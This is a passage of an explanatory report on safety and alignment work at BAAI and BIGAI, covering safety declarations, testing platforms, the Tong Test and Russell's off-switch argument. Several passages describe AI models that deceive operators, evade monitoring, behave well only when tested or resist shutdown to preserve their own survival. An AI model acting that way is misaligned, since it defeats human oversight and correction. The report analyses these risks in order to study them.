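| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Unconfirmed |

The Oxford statement called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. BAAI does not seem to have published the share it spends.

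It is unclear whether anyone from BAAI signed the London statement. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names four signatories, none of whom works for BAAI: Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the full statement, which is closer to Huang's idea of shields than the Beijing one was. It warns that groups with very few resources will gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and recommends protecting critical infrastructure, giving trusted defenders early access to models, and delaying wider release where tests justify it. It mentions loss of control only near the end, as a future risk.

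BAAI also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which it launched with Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes CnAISDA as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its Chinese name means "research network", which is more accurate than "association" because it links existing bodies. In July 2025, CnAISDA hosted the first plenary on safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference (Concordia AI, *Special Edition*). Membership gives BAAI a place in China's official safety diplomacy, but doesn't show how much safety work BAAI does.

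### Technical work

According to Logogram, BAAI does rather little about AI safety. The article argues that Huang's support for stronger defences does not seem to match how BAAI uses its resources, and that the institute "has not been a major producer of AI safety and security research". It contrasts BAAI with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has done much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

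BAAI runs a large testing platform, FlagEval, which it opened in 2023 to compare models. Most of the tests measure ability, but one category, "safety and values", covers the content of a model's answers, including political content. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so a good score probably reflects compliance with censorship as well as avoidance of harm.

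Testing a model's answers also cannot show whether people would keep control of it, because a model could refuse every forbidden question and still deceive its operators when it had something to gain. To test for that, researchers usually give an agent a task, some tools and a chance to evade its instructions or switch off its monitoring, then watch what it does. BAAI does not appear to have published a FlagEval test of this kind.

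BAAI's safety work has grown recently. In May 2026 it released FlagSafe, a security platform for large models, with Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and others. Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) lists three parts. "Red team" researchers attack models to find weaknesses, "blue team" researchers build defences, and "white box" researchers study the mechanisms inside a model. The white-box work addresses the first risk in the 2021 paper. The notice gives no results, and it is unclear whether FlagSafe tests for loss of control.

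BAAI also has ties to some good research, though most of the credit belongs to Peking University. Yang Yaodong, who heads an alignment laboratory at the university, has led a project on large-model safety at BAAI. His group's paper *Language Models Resist Alignment* won a best-paper award in 2025 at ACL, the main conference on language technology. The group found that safety training changes a model only shallowly, so a little further training can push it back towards its earlier behaviour.

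Logogram's judgement therefore still looks right, though FlagSafe could change that. Even FlagSafe mainly gathers several institutions' work on one platform, as BAAI's conference also does.

### The Entity List

On 25 March 2025 the US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List, which means companies need a licence to send it American goods, software or technology. The department said this was because BAAI had ties to the development of large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes, but it did not publish its evidence. BAAI said it was shocked, that the decision had no factual basis, and that Washington should withdraw it.

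The main objection to the blacklisting on safety grounds is that BAAI was one of the few Chinese institutions that regularly brought the two sides together. The United States blacklisted it about six weeks after it helped launch China's counterpart to the American safety institute. But an institute can hold safety forums and also help the military, so BAAI's record as a host does not disprove the department's charge.

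The listing has not cut BAAI off from foreign scientists. Bengio lectured at its conference less than three months later, and two Americans, Diffie and the reinforcement-learning pioneer Andrew Barto, spoke there in 2026. The listing may not be why no one from BAAI signed in Shanghai. Zeng and Yang, who had both signed in Beijing and Venice, did not sign in Shanghai either, and this time the Chinese hosts were Shanghai institutions.

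The listing is more likely to harm closer cooperation. American export rules do not cover published research, so scientists can still discuss it with BAAI. But they may need a licence to share unpublished testing methods or software, and cautious institutions often go further than the law requires. In 2019, for example, the engineering society IEEE briefly barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers after the company joined the same list. The London statement calls for the leading AI countries to share information about AI-enabled cyber threats, much of which would be of little use once public.

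## What has BIGAI said and done about alignment?

BIGAI treats alignment as part of designing an AI system. Zhu thinks a general agent needs values before it can do anything useful on its own, and he says that giving it the right values is a way to make it safe.

### A "heart" for the machine

Zhu calls this project 为机器立心, "establishing a heart for the machine". The phrase echoes the eleventh-century Confucian Zhang Zai, who wrote about establishing a heart for heaven and earth. The Chinese word 心 means both heart and mind. In CGTN's *Chinese philosophy aligns well with development of AI*, Zhu draws on two later Confucians. He follows Wang Yangming in treating the heart as a system of values, and argues that machines without needs do not know what to do. He takes the view of the heart as a process of learning from Zhu Xi, whose idea of "texture" he also cites. "Texture" is probably 理, the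 pattern that runs through things.

Wang Yangming believed that people are born knowing right from wrong. Nobody can assume this of a machine, so BIGAI has to supply the values. *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* represents them as value functions covering an agent's urges, preferences and social affections, as well as benefits to itself or a group.

Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, give the example of a cup standing dangerously close to the edge of a table. Suppose Tong Tong is drawing nearby. Its value functions give the present state 5 points for the pleasure of drawing and 3 for safety, or 8 in all. If it got up and moved the cup, drawing would fall to 4 but safety would rise to 9, making 13. Tong Tong therefore moves the cup, although nobody has asked it to. If safety counted for only a tenth as much, the totals would be 5.3 and 4.9, and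 Tong Tong would go on drawing. (The numbers are invented.)

Tong Tong can see and lift the cup equally well in both cases, so its behaviour depends on the scores. Peng and colleagues suggest that engineers can write the scores in, for example by giving human safety a high value, or that people can correct them through feedback. For the feedback method, they cite an experiment that Zhu and others published in 2022.

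### The scouting experiment

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2022) tested whether robots and people could learn each other's priorities while working together. It is early work and only partly BIGAI's, since three of the nine authors, including Zhu, listed BIGAI alongside UCLA, and the participants were students in California.

Participants played a browser game in which a human commander and three simulated robot scouts had to find a safe path across an unknown map of 20 by 20 squares. The scouts could see nearby squares, but only the commander knew how much each of the four goals mattered: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting gold. The researchers gave each commander weights for these goals, adding up to 100%. If time had most of the weight, for instance, the scouts should leave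 some of the gold behind.

The scouts began by assuming that each goal had a weight of 25%. A round then went as follows:

1. Each scout proposed the route that looked best under the team's current estimate of the weights.
2. The commander accepted or rejected each proposal.
3. The scouts revised their estimate.
4. Scouts with accepted routes followed them as far as they could. The others chose new routes using the revised estimate and set off without asking again.

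To learn from the answers, the scouts used a model of how likely the commander was to accept a route:

P(accept) = e^(βA) / (e^(βA) + e^(βB))

Here A is the weighted score the scouts expect if the team's plan includes the route, B is the score they expect if it does not, and β measures how reliably the commander picks the better option. The scouts shifted their weights in the direction that made the commander's actual answers more probable.

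Suppose a detour to a suspicious device gains two points for investigation and loses one for time, and β is 4. Under equal weights, A is 0.25 higher than B, so the commander should accept with a probability of about 73%. If time has 70% of the weight and the other goals 10% each, A is 0.5 lower than B and the probability falls to 12%. A rejection therefore suggests that time matters more than the scouts assumed.

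The scouts also assumed that the commander was trying to teach them. The commander could answer three proposals in eight different combinations, and a helpful commander would pick the one that moved the scouts' estimate closest to the truth. The scouts therefore learned more by comparing the answers they received with those they could have received. People make a similar inference when someone asks for warm coffee, since a person who wanted it hot would probably have said so.

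Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned the commanders to three groups that received different amounts of explanation. Of the 167 students who passed a test on the rules, the researchers excluded 19 for failing attention checks and 13 as statistical outliers, leaving 135, or 45 per group.

| Group | What commanders saw | Scouts' agreement with the true priorities | Commanders' understanding of the scouts | Average game |
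|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | The route | 0.2 | Did not improve | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanation | The route and its main benefit | 0.4 | Improved | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanation | Also its costs and the scouts' current priorities | 0.5 | Improved most | 32.3 minutes |

The agreement scores use Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The scouts' learning did not differ significantly between brief and full explanations, but full explanations helped commanders judge what the scouts believed. The commanders' trust in the scouts did not differ significantly between groups.

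BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023) calls the results "remarkable" and reports that the robots aligned with the user's values as early as 25% into the game. This is too generous, because the robots' estimates levelled off at about that point but were still often wrong. Four goals make six pairs, and a score of 0.5 means ordering roughly four or five of those pairs correctly, when guessing would get three.

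The finding about explanations is stronger. The scouts in all three groups used the same learning method, so the commanders who received explanations must have given more useful answers. This matters for alignment because people cannot correct a machine's priorities very well if they don't know what those priorities are.

In the experiment, the scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake. The researchers thought this might be why explanations did not affect trust. They called the work a first step and left it to future work to determine whether better alignment improves performance.

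Learning human values in general is much harder than this game, because in ordinary life most of the difficulty is in finding out what the goals are. The scouts knew all four possible goals in advance and only had to estimate their weights. If a commander had also wanted them to avoid waking residents along the route, they could never have learned it, because their model included only those four goals.

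BIGAI does not appear to have published a larger version of the experiment. Li, Shi and colleagues later took up the same problem in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, but they work at Wuhan University of Technology. BIGAI's later papers are mostly about building and testing agents that have values. In December 2025, Sun and colleagues reported that agents in BIGAI's TongSIM simulator had significant trouble following social norms. None of these agents was Tong Tong, but the result shows that the problem remains open.

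### The Tong Test

Peng, Zhu and colleagues proposed the Tong Test to grade an agent's values as well as its abilities. They divide ability into vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning, each with five levels based partly on milestones of infant development. Values also have five levels, rising from physical and survival needs through emotional and social values to the values of a group. An agent's result is a list of six numbers, one for each kind of ability and one for values.

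The examiners test abilities by setting tasks, and test values by putting the agent in a scene without a goal and watching what it chooses to do. An agent that moves a cup away from an edge gets credit for valuing safety. Other scenes might include a crying baby, or spilled coffee beside a hundred-dollar bill that the agent should not throw away as rubbish. The platform generates new scenes for each test so that an agent cannot memorize the answers.

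Testing what an agent does without instructions is useful because most AI tests measure only how well an agent carries out a task. But a good action can have several causes. An agent might move the cup because it cares about safety, because its training included many cups, or because it has detected that it is being tested. New scenes help rule out memorization, but they do little to detect an agent that behaves well only during tests.

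The value scale also does not measure safety directly. An agent could display survival needs, affection and group loyalty, yet still put its own survival first when these conflict. Peng and colleagues do not appear to describe a test in which a person tries to switch the agent off or change its values.

Zhu said in the abstract of a 2025 talk, ICLR's *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, that the Tong Test put Tong Tong at the level of a three- or four-year-old. 肖 (2026) reports in *WAIC 2026｜朱松纯：通用智能，必须先回答“何以为人”* that Tong Tong has since come first in an "authoritative evaluation" and beaten models such as GPT-5 on six tasks, but does not name the evaluation. GPT-5 was no longer a leading model by then.

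### Should a machine have needs of its own?

Stuart Russell, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), starts from the problem of control. He asks how people can keep power forever over machines that become more powerful than they are, as recorded in CHAI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). He proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences and should remain uncertain about what those preferences are.

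A machine that is unsure whether an action will help its user has a reason to accept correction. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that the action will gain the user 10 points and a 40% chance that it will lose the user 10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average. Letting the user decide is worth 6 on average if the user knows which outcome will happen and can stop a bad action. A machine that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, and may treat the off switch only as an obstacle.

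A machine that values its own survival has a further reason to resist being switched off, because it would lose something even if it agreed that its user was right. Zhu's design raises this concern because survival needs are at the bottom of the Tong Test's value scale. In his essay *AI: The Era of Big Integration*, Zhu writes that if the crow he wants AI to resemble were a robot, its everyday goal would be to survive.

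Zhu argues that an agent without needs would not know what to do. But Russell's machine could also move the cup, because it could infer that the family would not want it to fall. The machine needs some goal, but that goal can be to serve people. Peng and colleagues argue more convincingly that an agent whose values have the same basic dimensions as a person's could learn that person's preferences from only a few interactions. This fits Zhu's hope of learning from small data. But to help a hungry baby, an agent may only need to understand hunger, which it could perhaps do without being hungry itself.

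The scouts in the 2022 experiment were closer to Russell's idea than to Tong Tong, because they had no needs of their own and tried to serve the commander's priorities. BIGAI's main experimental evidence on alignment therefore comes from agents that lack the needs Zhu considers essential. But the scouts did not fully follow Russell's idea. After a rejection, they acted on their best guess, however unsure they were, and gave the commander no chance to veto the new route.

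Zhu told the ICLR audience that morality and social norms emerge from his framework "as a solution to AGI safety". He does not seem to have published evidence that they reliably do. The framework also lets an agent explore new kinds of value, which might include ones its makers would reject. Peng and colleagues seem to recognize this danger, as they call it "essential" to build separate systems that constrain the agent's tasks and behaviour. Their advice is sensible, but it means that good values are not enough. BIGAI does not appear to have published a design for such a system.

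SafeAI's *Distinctive Voices* announces a public panel on AGI and alignment with Zhu and Russell, moderated by Mark Nitzberg of Russell's centre. The announcement is undated, and no transcript or recording has been found, so it is unclear whether the panel took place or how Zhu would answer Russell on control. Russell said in his July 2024 talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* that most of the researchers present thought human control was essential.

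### Zhu on fears of AI

Zhu addressed fears of AI in a speech at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026. According to the text on Sina, he said companies had used three ideas to attract investment: that large models are AGI, that making them bigger will produce AGI, and that AI may wipe out humanity. He said warnings of extinction had led to summits, new research institutes and calls for a pause, but were to a considerable extent marketing by AI start-ups, because calling a technology dangerous also makes it sound powerful. His main example was Anthropic, which he accused of withholding its Mythos 5 model as too dangerous and then seeking a trillion-dollar valuation. He called this "Oppenheimer-style marketing", but added that AI safety and regulation do matter.

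Companies do have this incentive, but a profitable warning can still be true. Zhu's explanation also does not fit Hinton, who left Google to speak out, or Huang, who backed a pause. Zhu himself had invoked the atomic bomb when asking for state funding.

Another part of the speech is in tension with this argument. Zhu describes how the US government made Anthropic cut off foreign users from its most advanced models in June 2026, and concludes that frontier AI has become a strategic resource. If the models are that powerful, it is harder to dismiss talk of their dangers as a sales pitch.

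The speech's table of contents has ten headings, on subjects such as the AI bubble, social intelligence, industry and the meaning of life. None mentions safety or loss of control, though Zhu may still have discussed them in the speech. According to 肖, Zhu said that an AGI's behaviour must come from its own values and conform to human ethics. 肖 does not report Zhu explaining what people should do if those values turn out to be wrong.

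Zhu is more concerned about what will happen to people when AI works as intended than about people being unable to stop a machine. In a speech on 27 June 2026, he asked how people could keep their agency as machines became more capable, and how people and machines could trust each other. He predicted that standardized work would disappear faster and that a few highly skilled people would take most of the rewards. He argued that people should respond by cultivating 德力 ("moral power"), which includes judging what is worth doing.

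### Links with other safety researchers

BIGAI is less visible than BAAI in China's safety diplomacy. Concordia AI lists eight founding members of CnAISDA, including Peking University but not BIGAI. The list may be incomplete, and Zhu could take part through the university. It is unclear whether anyone from BIGAI has signed an IDAIS statement. Russell helped convene the first IDAIS meeting, according to CHAI.

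Yang Yaodong, the alignment researcher who led a safety project at BAAI, has also contributed to BIGAI's work. Peng and colleagues thank him, among others, for helping develop the Tong Test paper and its five levels. No affiliation line or official page has been found listing him at BIGAI, so he may have helped only as a colleague at Peking University.

Peking University is the clearest link between the two institutes' work on alignment. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu et al., 2023), a long survey of the field, lists Yang, Zhu and Gao Wen as co-authors, all under Peking University. Gao had also co-written Huang's 2021 paper on the dangers of AGI. According to the survey's abstract, risks from misalignment grow as AI systems become more capable, which is much closer to Huang's view in 2021 than to Zhu's speech in 2026.
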